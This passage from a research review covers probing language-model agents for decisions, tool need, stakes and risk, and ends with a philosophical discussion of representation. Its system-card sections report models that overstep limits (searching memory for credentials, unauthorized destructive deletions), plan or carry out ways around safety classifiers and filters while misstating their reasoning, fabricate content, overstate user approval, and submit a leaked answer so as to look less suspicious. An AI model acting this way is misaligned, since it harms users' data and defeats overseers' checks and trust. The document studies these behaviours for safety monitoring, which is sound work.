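In a different task, forced answering placed the decision much later. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid drawn in text to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the model reasoned and then moved left, right, up or down. The researchers forced a choice at up to 80 points in the reasoning for each of 1,276 decisions.

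Before any reasoning, the move that the model eventually made had a mean probability of 0.34, compared with 0.25 if all four moves were equally likely. This small lead partly reflects a bias towards moving right. The early probability averaged 0.66 when the model eventually moved right, 0.37 when it moved left, and 0.14 when it moved up or down. Over the last quarter of the reasoning, the mean probability of the eventual move was 0.92.

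Okcu and colleagues define commitment as the point after which the preferred move no longer changes. The preferred move changed an average of 6.0 times before that point, and the median commitment came 49 percent of the way through the reasoning. Where the model also committed explicitly in the text, the forced choice had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

Judged by interventions, many decisions were still open when forced answering showed a near-certain move. The researchers inserted a sentence claiming that the runner-up move was correct. The forced choice always switched to that move if the probability of the eventual move had been below 0.7, and it switched 62.5 percent of the time even when that probability had been 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6 percent of cases.

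Before the reasoning, probes detected with 100 percent accuracy whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open, even in states held out from training. This is a modest result because the prompt contains both facts, but it is a clear case of information about the situation being available before the move was settled.

Later changes in the model's preferred move also rarely came with a change in how accurately it reported the facts. In a smaller set of decisions, the researchers asked the model six questions about its surroundings throughout its reasoning. The preferred move changed 682 times, and at least one answer switched between correct and incorrect in only 14 of those cases.

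### Why the dates differ

The two tasks require different amounts of reasoning. A prompt often makes it obvious whether a suitable tool exists, while the best move on the grid depends on a route past walls and a door. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between easy and hard questions. On MMLU, a set of mostly recall questions, probes and forced answering accurately predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer from the start of its reasoning, well before another model could infer it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

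*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) forced a model to answer forecasting questions before any reasoning. On 67 percent of questions, this early answer matched the one the model gave most often after reasoning.

The measures also differ, so the same state can look like a finished decision on one and a faint tendency on another. AUROC compares runs, whereas a forced answer concerns a single run. Suppose a model forced to act before reasoning would call a tool with probability 0.3 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the rest, and that after reasoning it calls the tool on exactly the first half. The early probabilities rank the prompts perfectly, giving an AUROC of 1. But the more likely early action is "no call" on every prompt, which matches the final action only half the time. The mean early probability of the final action is (0.3 + 0.9)/2 = 0.6, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

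A failed probe is also only weak evidence that a model hasn't decided. Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance at every layer, but probes that pooled many tokens through learned attention could decode the final answer. The information was either spread over the reasoning or located at tokens that the simpler probes didn't cover.

The choice of examples can also affect how early the model appears to decide. Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the model answered correctly without reasoning, which removes many of the decisions that might have come earliest. In the remaining runs, gpt-oss-20b, the model used in the grid task, committed on average between 43 and 68 percent of the way through, depending on the dataset. Applying both an action probe and forced answering to the same grid runs would help separate the effects of the task and the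 measure.

### Whether a tool is needed and whether the model calls it

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared a concept with an action by training one probe for whether a tool was needed and another for whether the model would call it. They had each model answer every question ten times without tools and labelled a tool as needed if the model failed at least once, so the same question could need a tool for one model but not for another. The questions came from 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability.

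Four Qwen and Llama models often called a calculator or search tool when they didn't need it, or failed to call one when they did. The mismatch ranged from 26.5 to 54.0 percent on arithmetic and from 30.8 to 41.8 percent on TruthfulQA.

The researchers tested both probes at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question. On arithmetic, the need probe could read need across broad regions of the middle and late layers in most models. On TruthfulQA, it could do so at only a few positions near the end of the question, mainly in the Llama models. The length of an arithmetic expression and the size of its numbers indicate how hard it is, so the need probe may have used those cues.

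Probes could predict the coming call at more combinations of layer and token. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cheng and colleagues probed all 80 layers at the last five tokens. The table gives the share of these positions where each probe reached a Matthews correlation of at least 0.4, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect classification.

| Questions | Need readable | Call readable |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 86.25% | 98.75% |
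| TruthfulQA | 39.50% | 90.25% |

These maps do not show that the model first represents the need and then decides to call the tool. Cheng and colleagues assume that order when they describe tool use as a stage of "cognition" followed by a stage of action. At the last token, the two directions were nearly at right angles in the late layers. As with harmfulness and refusal, this is weak evidence that the representations are independent.

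Their interventions are more informative about the action than about the need. In two models, steering along the call direction corrected 94.5 to 100 percent of the mismatched choices on arithmetic. They didn't steer along the need direction because they held that a model's internal assessment can't be observed. That test could still be useful, because an increase in calls would suggest that the model uses information about need when it chooses. Using the need probe to force or block calls reduced Qwen3 8B's mismatches on arithmetic from 41.6 to 9.4 percent, so the probe contains useful information that the model's own choices don't fully reflect.

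*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same combination in six models. Probes at the last token of the prompt predicted whether a tool was needed with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96, yet Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks that could mostly be answered without tools. Each probe used the activations of all layers, so the result cannot show at which layer the information appears.

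### Comparing onsets

A fair comparison of when a concept and an action appear would go through these steps:

1. Fit both probes on the same runs, using the same layers, token positions, data splits and type of classifier.
2. Fix the rule for an onset before looking at the results.
3. Run the controls separately for each label, including a text-only classifier, shuffled labels, and a probe for the next action the model is about to mention.
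4. Test the concept among runs that end in the same action, and the action among runs where the concept is the same.
5. Recompute both onsets on many random resamples of the runs, and report how often the order holds.

The layer where a probe scores highest is a poor guide to where a property first becomes readable. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for three properties of a request. On validation data, the probes scored highest at layer 7 for whether the request needed processing such as a calculation, layer 14 for whether it needed outside information, and layer 16 for whether it would change anything, as a booking or deletion does. Any of these properties may have been readable at an earlier layer.

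*Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) also reports the earliest layer within one standard error of the peak, so small differences between neighboring layers matter less. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses a stricter rule to determine when word categories become readable during training. The accuracy must pass a threshold and stay above it for the next two checkpoints. The same rule could apply to three consecutive layers, with a threshold based on the scores of probes trained on shuffled labels.

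Even a sustained score can make a concept seem to appear too early if the probe detects wording. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) found accuracy peaks in very early layers for some components of emotion, but the probes from those layers did poorly when applied to later ones. The paper suggests sentence length as one possible cue. Text-only classifiers can reveal such cues. Choo and colleagues' text-only classifiers identified all three properties correctly for 83 to 86 percent of requests, compared with 92 to 95 percent for the probes. When the requests contained misleading words, accuracy fell to 36 to 39 percent for the text-only classifiers and 58 to 62 percent for the probes.

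#### Holding the action constant

The arithmetic results for Qwen3 8B from Cheng and colleagues show why the fourth step is necessary:

| | Model called the tool | Model answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed | 438 | 140 |
| Tool not needed | 1,526 | 1,896 |

The model called the tool in 76 percent of the cases where it needed the tool and 45 percent of the cases where it did not. A probe that detected only whether the model was about to call the tool would therefore predict need with an AUROC of about 0.66. Among the 1,964 runs with a call, the same probe would score 0.5, because the model made a call in all of them. A probe that detects need should still separate the 438 cases from the 1,526.

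The reverse test is a better way to find out when the model decides. In the folder example, a researcher would take only folders with no backup and compare runs where the agent deleted the folder with runs where it asked first. A probe can't tell these runs apart by detecting that the folder is irreplaceable, since every folder is. It could still use other features of the request, so the text-only control is still needed.

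#### How unequal probes fake an order

When two signals appear at the same layer, the one that is easier to read can seem to appear first. Suppose a concept and an action both start to become readable at layer 1, and the separation d′ grows by 0.2 per layer for the concept and 0.1 for the action. If the threshold is an AUROC of 0.75, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95 for bell-shaped scores of equal spread, the concept passes it at layer 5 and the action at layer 10. The concept therefore seems to appear five layers earlier.

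Noisy labels can lead a researcher to miss the decision. Because models sample their words at random, the same internal state can lead to a tool call in one run and a direct answer in the next. If chance reverses 20 percent of the action labels in a balanced dataset, a probe that reads the model's underlying inclination perfectly has an AUROC of only 0.80. A researcher who requires an AUROC of at least 0.85 would conclude that the decision never appeared.

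Rare labels also distort some measures. A probe that catches 80 percent of positive cases and wrongly flags 20 percent of negative ones has a Matthews correlation of 0.60 if half the cases are positive, but 0.46 if 14 percent are. In the Qwen3 8B data above, roughly half the cases are positive for calls and 14 percent for need, so the same cut-off of 0.4 is harder for the need probe to reach.

Dividing each probe's curve by its own maximum removes some of the difference in quality between the probes but adds another bias. The action probe's score often approaches 1 just before the model writes the action, which raises the curve's maximum and makes it reach half that maximum later. A better check is to weaken the stronger probe, by training it on fewer examples or adding noise, until both probes do equally well at a point where both labels are clearly readable. The order in which the two curves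 rise should then be the same at several thresholds.

To test whether a probe is sensitive enough, the researcher plants artificial signals of known strength in the activations and finds the weakest one that each probe can detect. If the action probe misses a planted signal at layer 8, its failure to find a decision there is only weak evidence that the decision is absent.

*Beyond Decodability* (2026) predicts the activation from several properties at once and measures how much of the variance each explains after accounting for the others. Doing this at each layer would be another way to compare the concept and action labels, on a common scale. However, a property that explains little of the variance can still affect what the model does.

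If the order survives these checks, a researcher can test whether the concept influences the decision by editing the concept at a point where the action is not yet readable. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) applied this approach to models that judge whether they have seen enough of a video to answer a question. At every layer where a probe read this judgment with an AUROC above about 0.72, another probe could read the model's answer with an AUROC of at least 0.90. An edit there might have changed the answer directly, so the experiment used a middle layer, where the judgment was harder to read but so was the answer.

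## Probing for stakes, risk and overstepping in models that act

Agents can do serious damage while carrying out requests that don't seem harmful, so a probe for harmful requests may detect nothing in the request to delete thesis_data. Probes for stakes, and features for unsafe or forbidden actions, are closer to what an agent would need to represent to avoid such damage.

### A probe for high stakes

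McKenzie and colleagues' stakes probe reads layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. Their definition of high stakes includes harmless requests, such as asking a chatbot for medical or investment advice, because a wrong answer could have serious consequences.

GPT-4o wrote the training data, starting with pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, that shared a subject area, type of user and type of impact. In one pair, the subject was the environment, the users were teachers and students, and the impact was permanent harm. The high-stakes situation was a chemical plant discharging untreated waste into the sea, and the low-stakes one was pupils losing interest in a school composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, varying the tone, length, style and language, but was instructed to keep the two messages in a pair as similar as possible.

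GPT-4o also rated each message's stakes from 1 to 10 and gave its confidence in the rating. The researchers dropped messages with middling stakes or low confidence, and those that depended most on telltale words, which left about 8,000. The pairs are only loosely matched, since pollution and compost differ in topic as well as stakes. A classifier based on word counts was 88.9 percent accurate on the training data, using words such as "crisis" for high stakes and "whiskers" for low stakes.

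McKenzie and colleagues tried the mean, the maximum, the last token, learned attention, the highest average score over any 40 consecutive tokens, and a softmax probe. The softmax probe weights each token in proportion to exp(*s*/5), where *s* is the token's own score, so it needs only one learned vector. Learned attention did best on the development data, but the softmax probe slightly outperformed it on the test data.

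The probes' AUROC was above 0.99 on new messages from GPT-4o. It averaged about 0.916 on six outside collections, which is better evidence because those texts differ from the training data in source, vocabulary and length. GPT-4o labelled these texts too, and the researchers again removed ambiguous cases. They give exact AUROCs for two of the collections and show the others in charts.

| Collection | Content | Test examples | Human agreement with GPT-4o's labels | Result for the probes |
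|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Conversations with harmful requests | 2,984 | 89% | AUROC 0.95 |
| Aya Redteaming | Multilingual prompts meant to elicit harmful answers | 1,513 | 75% | AUROC 0.90 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations with tool use | 734 | 87% | Roughly level with language-model monitors |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 | 93% | Roughly level with language-model monitors |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 84% | Roughly level with language-model monitors |
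| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 92% | Worse than almost all language-model monitors |

The medical collections are the most useful for telling stakes apart from refusal. A chat model has little reason to refuse a doctor's report, so a probe probably doesn't succeed there by detecting an upcoming refusal. In HH-RLHF and Aya Redteaming, by contrast, high stakes and harmful intent probably overlap. A text-only classifier did much worse than the attention probe on the outside collections, so the probe was using more than vocabulary.

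The probe's scores depend on uncertain labels. GPT-4o labeled both the training and test data. When the researchers rated 20 examples from each collection themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o 86.7 percent of the time but with one another only 77.6 percent. GPT-4o's labels therefore seem reasonable, but the probe may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. The test sets also exclude ambiguous cases, so the AUROC would probably be lower on ordinary conversations.

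#### Cost and comparison with language models

When prompted to classify the same texts, Llama 3.3 70B did better than a probe on its activations. The size of the difference is unclear, because the prompted model's mean AUROC is 0.929 in one appendix and 0.970 in another. Probes on smaller models did slightly worse, with 0.913 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.887 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The probe's main advantage is that it needs far less compute than a separate monitor. The researchers estimate that an attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while Llama 3.1 8B used as a monitor needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. The comparison assumes that the assistant is already running on Llama 3.3 70B, so its activations are available without extra computation.

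In an online summary, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe is used raised its mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than every language-model monitor they tried. However, they didn't fine-tune the language models on the same examples, so the comparison doesn't show which method benefits more from them.

Combining the probe with a language model beat either method alone for all but the strongest language model. The researchers sent texts with middling probe scores to the language model and averaged the two scores. Even a fine-tuned model with one billion parameters, which did worse than the probe on its own, improved the combined result, so the two methods must make partly different mistakes.

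#### Where the stakes probe fails

A single word can cause the probe to misclassify a message. When a user asked whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through the emergency exit, the probe classified the message as high-stakes. Without the word "emergency", it classified the same message as low-stakes. Reassuring phrases such as "minor wound" or "responsible money laundering" lowered the probe's score, as did humor and placing a request for ways to harass people after a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

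Missing context is a more serious problem for agents. Looking up a stock price is routine, but it becomes high-stakes if a financial company will trade on the answer. The probe missed many ToolACE cases in which the stakes depended on details of how a company was using the agent that weren't in the prompt. A probe can't recover a fact that the model never received, but in the thesis_data example, the conversation does at least contain the error message about the backup drive.

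None of these experiments tests whether Llama uses the information about stakes when it chooses what to do.

### Knowing a risk and acting on it

Behavioral tests suggest that agents often fail to use what they know about risk. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with ToolEmu, an environment in which a language model simulates the results of tool calls. They selected 328 distinct runs that contained a risky action from several agents' attempts at 144 tasks, and turned each into three tests.

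In the knowledge test, the model reads a general description of the run and has to say whether it is risky. For example, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and an agent deletes files without checking whether they are important. In the identification test, the model answers the same question about the full record of the run, including the tool calls and their results. For the execution test, the researchers cut the run off before the risky action and let the model continue as the agent. Another language model grades the new action for safety from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as a pass.

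| Test | Pass rates across models |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Above 98% |
| Identification | 60.3–88.4% |
| Execution | 4.8–25.6% |

The models dated from 2023 to early 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. Among them, more capable models did not have a smaller gap between identification and execution (rank correlation −0.06), and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a similar gap to the others.

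The three pass rates are also not directly comparable. Every run contained a risky action, so a model that labeled everything risky would have a 100% pass rate on the first two tests. The execution test used situations where an agent had already gone wrong, and only the highest grade counted as a pass.

A comparison within the execution test avoids these problems. Adding safety instructions to the prompt raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 9.1 to 53.6 percent and DeepSeek-R1's from 15.6 to 69.2 percent. The models evidently could avoid many of the risky actions but often didn't without the instructions. The instructions may have helped them recognize the risks, or may only have made them less likely to act in general.

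Tang and colleagues then had a second instance of the same model check each proposed action, using a general description of the run like those in the knowledge test. Pass rates rose to 72.3 percent for GPT-4o and 78.1 percent for DeepSeek-R1, so the models were better at criticizing risky actions than at avoiding them.

Such tests can't show whether a model that takes a risky action fails to represent the risk at that moment, or represents it and goes ahead anyway. Telling these apart requires looking at the model's activations during the action.

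### Risk features during transgressive actions

Anthropic did this in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Early versions of the model sometimes took destructive or forbidden actions to finish a user's task. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and examined which features were active during these episodes. They also used a text decoder to describe individual activations.

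Because all the features come from one layer, they can't show whether the model represents risk at an earlier depth than it represents its choice. They can show when each feature is active in the text the model reads and writes:

| What the model did | Feature | When it was active |
|---|---|---|
| Searched a running program's memory for credentials it lacked | "Unsafe and risky code" | On and off throughout, peaking when the model proposed new ways to read the memory |
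| Tried to add a forbidden permission setting, then planned a way around the block | "Policy violation" | During the first attempt and when the model acknowledged the block |
| Emptied files because it had no tool for deleting them | "Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" | While the model considered the plan, before it acted |
| Used an answer that it had seen by accident and was not supposed to read | "Point of no return" | After it saw the answer, before it submitted it |

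In the first episode, the user wanted the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model said it had no credentials for signing, and the user objected that it had managed before. The model then began searching for credentials in places it had no reason to access. A feature for security risks was active during the first search and grew stronger during the memory search. Features for persisting after failure and for trying a fallback method were also active. Anthropic speculates that the drive to finish the task outweighed the model's assessment of the risk.

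This episode is not evidence that the "point of no return" feature represents irreversible actions. The model had seen the answer to its task because a search was accidentally too broad. The feature was active when the model wrote that it now had the data, and the text decoder described the activation as "I cannot undo seeing this information," which refers to the model's knowledge rather than to an action. To make the result look less suspicious, the model then submitted the answer with a wider margin of error than it needed, while features for avoiding suspicion were active.

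No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search. This fits with the model having found the answer by accident, and it shows that such features aren't active throughout every episode that ends badly.

An active feature still doesn't show that the model considers its action wrong. Code that reads another program's memory is risky no matter who writes it, so a feature for risky code might be active just because of what the code does. In the credentials episode, Anthropic similarly found evidence that the model represented its actions as possibly unsafe or beyond its limits, but no clear evidence that the model knew they were wrong.

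In the episode with the forbidden setting, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active while the model wrote its workaround. Yet earlier, when a safety classifier first blocked the setting, the text decoder described the model's plan as legitimate. The model could therefore have represented that it was getting around a check without treating this as a violation. The classifier caught the workaround too, and the model then stopped and wrote a script without the setting.

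#### From case studies to an alarm

These episodes all involve bad behavior, so they don't show how often the same features are active when an agent behaves well. Anthropic partly addressed this problem by using features to monitor transcripts from training. The system flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activity was in the top 1 percent relative to a reference set. A Claude model then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups with harmless explanations, such as the monitored model reading about deception or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

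The second step is necessary because false alarms add up. A system that monitored 100 independent features, each with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, would flag about 63 percent of ordinary transcripts at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real features overlap, so the figure would be lower, but monitoring many concepts would still produce far more false alarms than monitoring one.

### Restarting runs just before a destructive act

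To find out what influences destructive behavior, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive. It counted an action as destructive if it was hard or impossible to reverse and the user had either not adequately authorized it or explicitly ruled it out. Examples included deleting files the user hadn't mentioned and changing a live database in response to a question about it. The researchers cut each session off just before the destructive act and had the model continue from there many times to measure how often it acted destructively.

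They then repeated this while steering the model. The emotion vectors came from the model's activations on stories about characters who felt a given emotion. The persona vectors came from prompting models to take on different personalities. Three groups of vectors had reliable effects:

| Vectors added | Model stops to think | Destructive acts |
|---|---|---|
| Calm emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less often | More often |
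| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More often | Less often |
| Careful personas, such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" | More often | Less often |

The reported effect is the difference in behavior between adding a vector and subtracting it, so any disturbance that changes behavior the same way in both cases cancels out. This removes one common problem with steering experiments. However, the researchers tried many vectors and reported the groups that worked, so the effect sizes would need checking on new sessions.

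The same pattern appeared without steering. The researchers compared the steps just before a destructive act with the steps before the model stopped to think in otherwise similar sessions. Before destructive acts, positive emotion vectors were more active on average, while negative emotion and careful persona vectors were less active. A monitor that checked only for signs of fear or distress would therefore tend to miss these acts.

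Anthropic found that written deliberation usually made destructive acts less likely, apparently by making the risks more salient. It suggests that calm makes an agent more destructive because positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative emotions push it to stop and think. If so, the calm vectors might leave the model's representation of risk unchanged and only make it less likely to pause. One could test this by preventing deliberation in every run and checking whether the vectors still had an effect.

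Post-training may have strengthened part of this mechanism. The emotion vectors were about equally active in the base and post-trained models when both were given the same text, but the careful personas were more active in the post-trained model.

### Why amplifying a risk feature can prevent the risky act

Strongly amplifying the "unsafe and risky code" feature suppressed the credential search, and the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. If the feature simply pushed the model towards risky code, amplifying it should have made the search more common. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, but in this case the model no longer considered looking for credentials in memory and worked on the task by ordinary means.

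Anthropic's explanation is that the feature seems to represent both the content of a forbidden action and a negative judgment of it. Amplifying the feature slightly can make the idea more salient, while amplifying it strongly triggers refusal. In some other episodes, moderate amplification did increase the bad behavior, and higher strengths led to refusal.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that the model has to consider the risky action before it can either take it or refuse. Then

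*P*(acts) = *P*(considers it) × (1 − *P*(refuses after considering it))

With invented numbers, the outcomes might be:

| Feature | Considers the action | Refuses after considering it | Takes the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Unchanged | 60% | 10% | 54% |
| Moderately amplified | 90% | 20% | 72% |
| Strongly amplified | 100% | 95% | 5% |

The first and last rows have nearly the same rate of risky actions, but the model ignored the idea in one case and rejected it in the other. Anthropic could tell the two cases apart because it measured refusals separately.

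As further evidence for the negative judgment, Anthropic compared the feature's direction with its emotion vectors. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine similarity of 0.13. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions typically have a similarity of only 0.01 or 0.02, so the overlap is probably real. But it is small, since each emotion accounts for less than 2 percent of the feature vector's squared length (0.13² ≈ 0.017). Intense negative emotions also resemble one another, so the ten matches are not independent evidence. The refusals support the dual role better than this comparison does.

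This makes risk features harder to use as alarms. High activity might precede the risky action or a refusal, so a monitor that blocked the agent whenever the feature was active would also interrupt runs in which the model was about to stop on its own. Anthropic also found that the causal effects of individual features often shifted during post-training, so a steering result from one version of a model may not hold for the next.

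The researchers cut flagged sessions off before the bad action and compared how the base and post-trained models continued them. Post-training increased cheating on tasks and overeager behavior the most, and made concealment and destructive acts slightly less common. The tendency to act destructively therefore seems to come partly from pretraining, although a post-trained model wrote the text before the cut, and that text may have made the base model more likely to act destructively.

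### Awareness that the model does not mention

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic relied more on natural language autoencoders (NLAs). During most of post-training, probes monitored every transcript for concepts such as dishonesty. A Claude model with access to an NLA then checked the most concerning transcripts for signs that the activations didn't match the stated reasoning.

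In one case, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter had rejected its first attempt. The model then disguised the web address to get past the filter, while its written reasoning presented this step as a check of whether the network was reachable. On the tokens of the disguised address, the NLA's output described a deliberate attempt to bypass the filter. In another case, the model described an image in detail although it had received only a placeholder, and the NLA's output repeatedly described the content as fabricated. Both sets of NLA descriptions came from tokens the model wrote while misbehaving, so they do not show that it represented the problem beforehand.

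The image is the more convincing case, because anyone who knows programming could recognize the disguised address as a trick from the text alone, and the NLA might have done the same. Anthropic warns that a description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept. According to the card's summary, Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive, but neither of these cases is destructive.

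The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 applies similar methods to transcripts that behavioral monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. Anthropic sorted the findings into ten patterns, three of which concern harmful or unrequested actions:

- The model does something that it represents as wrong or against the rules, and describes it as routine.
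- The model reasons at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the NLA suggests that it has already decided.
- The model takes a consequential action that the user didn't request, but represents the user as having approved it.

The card doesn't report how often these patterns occur and includes no steering experiments to test them. An NLA description is weak evidence of when a model decided. Forcing the model to choose before it reasons would test the second pattern more directly.

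The third pattern matters most for scope. In the April episodes, features for violations were active while the model went ahead. If a model instead represents an approval that the user never gave, a probe for missing authorization might fail to activate when the user needs a warning. The approval might also exist only in the NLA's description, as a plausible reason for the action, and not in the model's representations. Comparing the NLA's descriptions with the output of a probe trained on authorized and unauthorized requests would help rule that out.

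Such behavior seems to be rare outside the laboratory. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized, and cases where it started other agents with permission checks turned off. Together, these made up fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs.

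The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 distinguishes between a state that is present and one that influences an action. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score from 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or the state has no connection to what the model does. A score of 6 or higher means the readings connect the state to a particular choice. Awareness of being tested scored 6 or higher in 43 percent of transcripts from an automated audit. cheema objects that the card barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behavior. The same objection would apply to awareness of wrongdoing, since a judge can find a plausible connection between a state and an action even if the state had no effect.

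### Reversibility, fragility and scope

The stakes probe and the Claude features cover some of what an agent would need to know before deleting a folder, but they don't isolate reversibility, fragility or reach.

McKenzie and colleagues' training data could help with two of these. It contains 381 messages from situations about permanent harm and 387 from situations about mass impact, which is close to reach. The researchers used these categories only to make the data more varied. Someone could train a probe on the pairs about permanent harm and test it on pairs about money or reputation. If it did equally well on both, it would be detecting stakes in general. A drop would suggest it had learned something more specific to permanence, although it might also have learned the topics of those situations.

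Anthropic's destructive sessions are more realistic, but every act in them was both hard to reverse and unauthorized. A researcher could add sessions with the other combinations, as in the crossed design for fragility and authorization, and use Waghmare and Sufi's five reversibility classes as labels. The researcher could then cut off every session before the action and test whether a feature follows reversibility or authorization, and whether it is active before the model acts.

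A feature for policy violations may not cover authorization either. It might activate when an agent ignores an explicit prohibition but not when the agent has to infer the limit from the request, as with Emily's emails.

Choo and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether a request would change anything, and this is perhaps the closest existing work to a probe for reversibility. It could separate reading a file from deleting one, but deleting a build cache and deleting the only copy of a database would both count as changes.

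## Judging whether an early concept is perceptual or an output check

Suppose someone trains the missing probe for fragility, and it separates irreplaceable folders from replaceable ones well before the agent acts. That could mean the model represents the folder as hard to restore, or that it is already preparing to ask for confirmation. To tell which, we would need to define what it means for an activation to represent something, then run experiments in which the two explanations predict different results.

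### What it takes to represent a property

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses the example of smoke to distinguish information from representation. Smoke carries information about fire because the two reliably occur together, whether or not any system uses that information. Similarly, an activation can share a lot of information with a property without representing it. It represents the property only if later processing also depends on what the activation is about.

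In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes that a language model's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information in its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

A successful probe is enough to show information. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activation, the information they share is

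*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

where *H* measures uncertainty in bits. A probe's expected loss cannot fall below the last term. With equal numbers of fragile and replaceable folders, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits on new examples indicates that the activations carry at least about 0.7 bits about fragility.

To test whether the model uses this information, a researcher reduces it and checks whether the model does its task worse. The edit has to work against every plausible way later layers might read the property, and it has to leave information about other properties intact. Otherwise, an edit meant to remove information about fragility might also damage information about which folder the user named, and the agent might ask for confirmation for that reason.

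A model may represent a concept wrongly or not represent it at all. Suppose an agent deletes a folder containing the only copy of a database. If its activations never carry information about fragility, the model has no representation of fragility that could be wrong. If they usually carry that information, but in this run had a value typical of a build cache, the model misrepresented the folder. Moving the activation towards the correct value should then make the agent stop and ask.

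*Representation in large language models* (2025) does not require a representation to be mostly accurate, because a mostly inaccurate one can still support success at a particular task. For instance, a signal that marked every folder as irreplaceable would prevent every loss. Errors are still useful for comparing the two readings. After a bad deletion, the model may have misjudged the folder on the perceptual reading, whereas on the output-check reading a check failed to block the command.

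Belief is a more demanding standard. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Applied to fragility, they would be:

- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right for folders whose status the model should know.
- Coherence: "this is the only copy" and "no other copy exists" give the same reading, and their negations give the opposite one.
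- Uniformity: the same way of reading works for folders, servers and wine glasses.
- Use: the model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, to work out what to write.

A probe's accuracy alone can be misleading. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had classified statements about common facts as true or false with more than 80 percent accuracy. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can be almost as consistent as one that tracks "this is true".

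Use is the hardest requirement to test because a belief's effect depends on the model's goal. True beliefs would help a model whether it was trying to inform people or deceive them, but it would write different things in each case. Similarly, a representation of fragility should help an agent both protect data_07 and choose the folder that is hardest to restore for a recovery drill. A check that only blocks deletions would help only with protecting data_07.

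### Perceiving a property or judging it

A belief that a model reached after pages of reasoning could meet all these standards, so meeting them does not show that a concept is perceptual. Philosophers have distinguished perceiving from judging mainly for human vision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* explains that many philosophers treat an experience, like a belief, as accurate under some conditions and inaccurate under others. An experience can still conflict with a belief, as when someone seems to see a fish in front of them but knows that there isn't one.

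Siegel and Byrne (2015), in *Rich or Thin?*, debate what vision can present. Byrne defends the thin view, on which vision presents only properties such as color, shape, texture and motion. Siegel argues that it can also present causes, emotions and opportunities for action. In Byrne's example, you see an apple on Siegel's desk and immediately believe that it is green, that it is edible and that Siegel likes apples. Both agree that your experience presents the apple's color but not Siegel's tastes, since if Siegel disliked apples, your belief would be mistaken but your experience would not. They disagree about whether the experience also presents the apple's edibility.

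Fragility, like edibility, concerns what would happen if someone acted on the thing. In such cases, Byrne credits vision with rich content only if thin content cannot explain what people do and experience. Comparing probes with the word-count baseline follows a similar rule.

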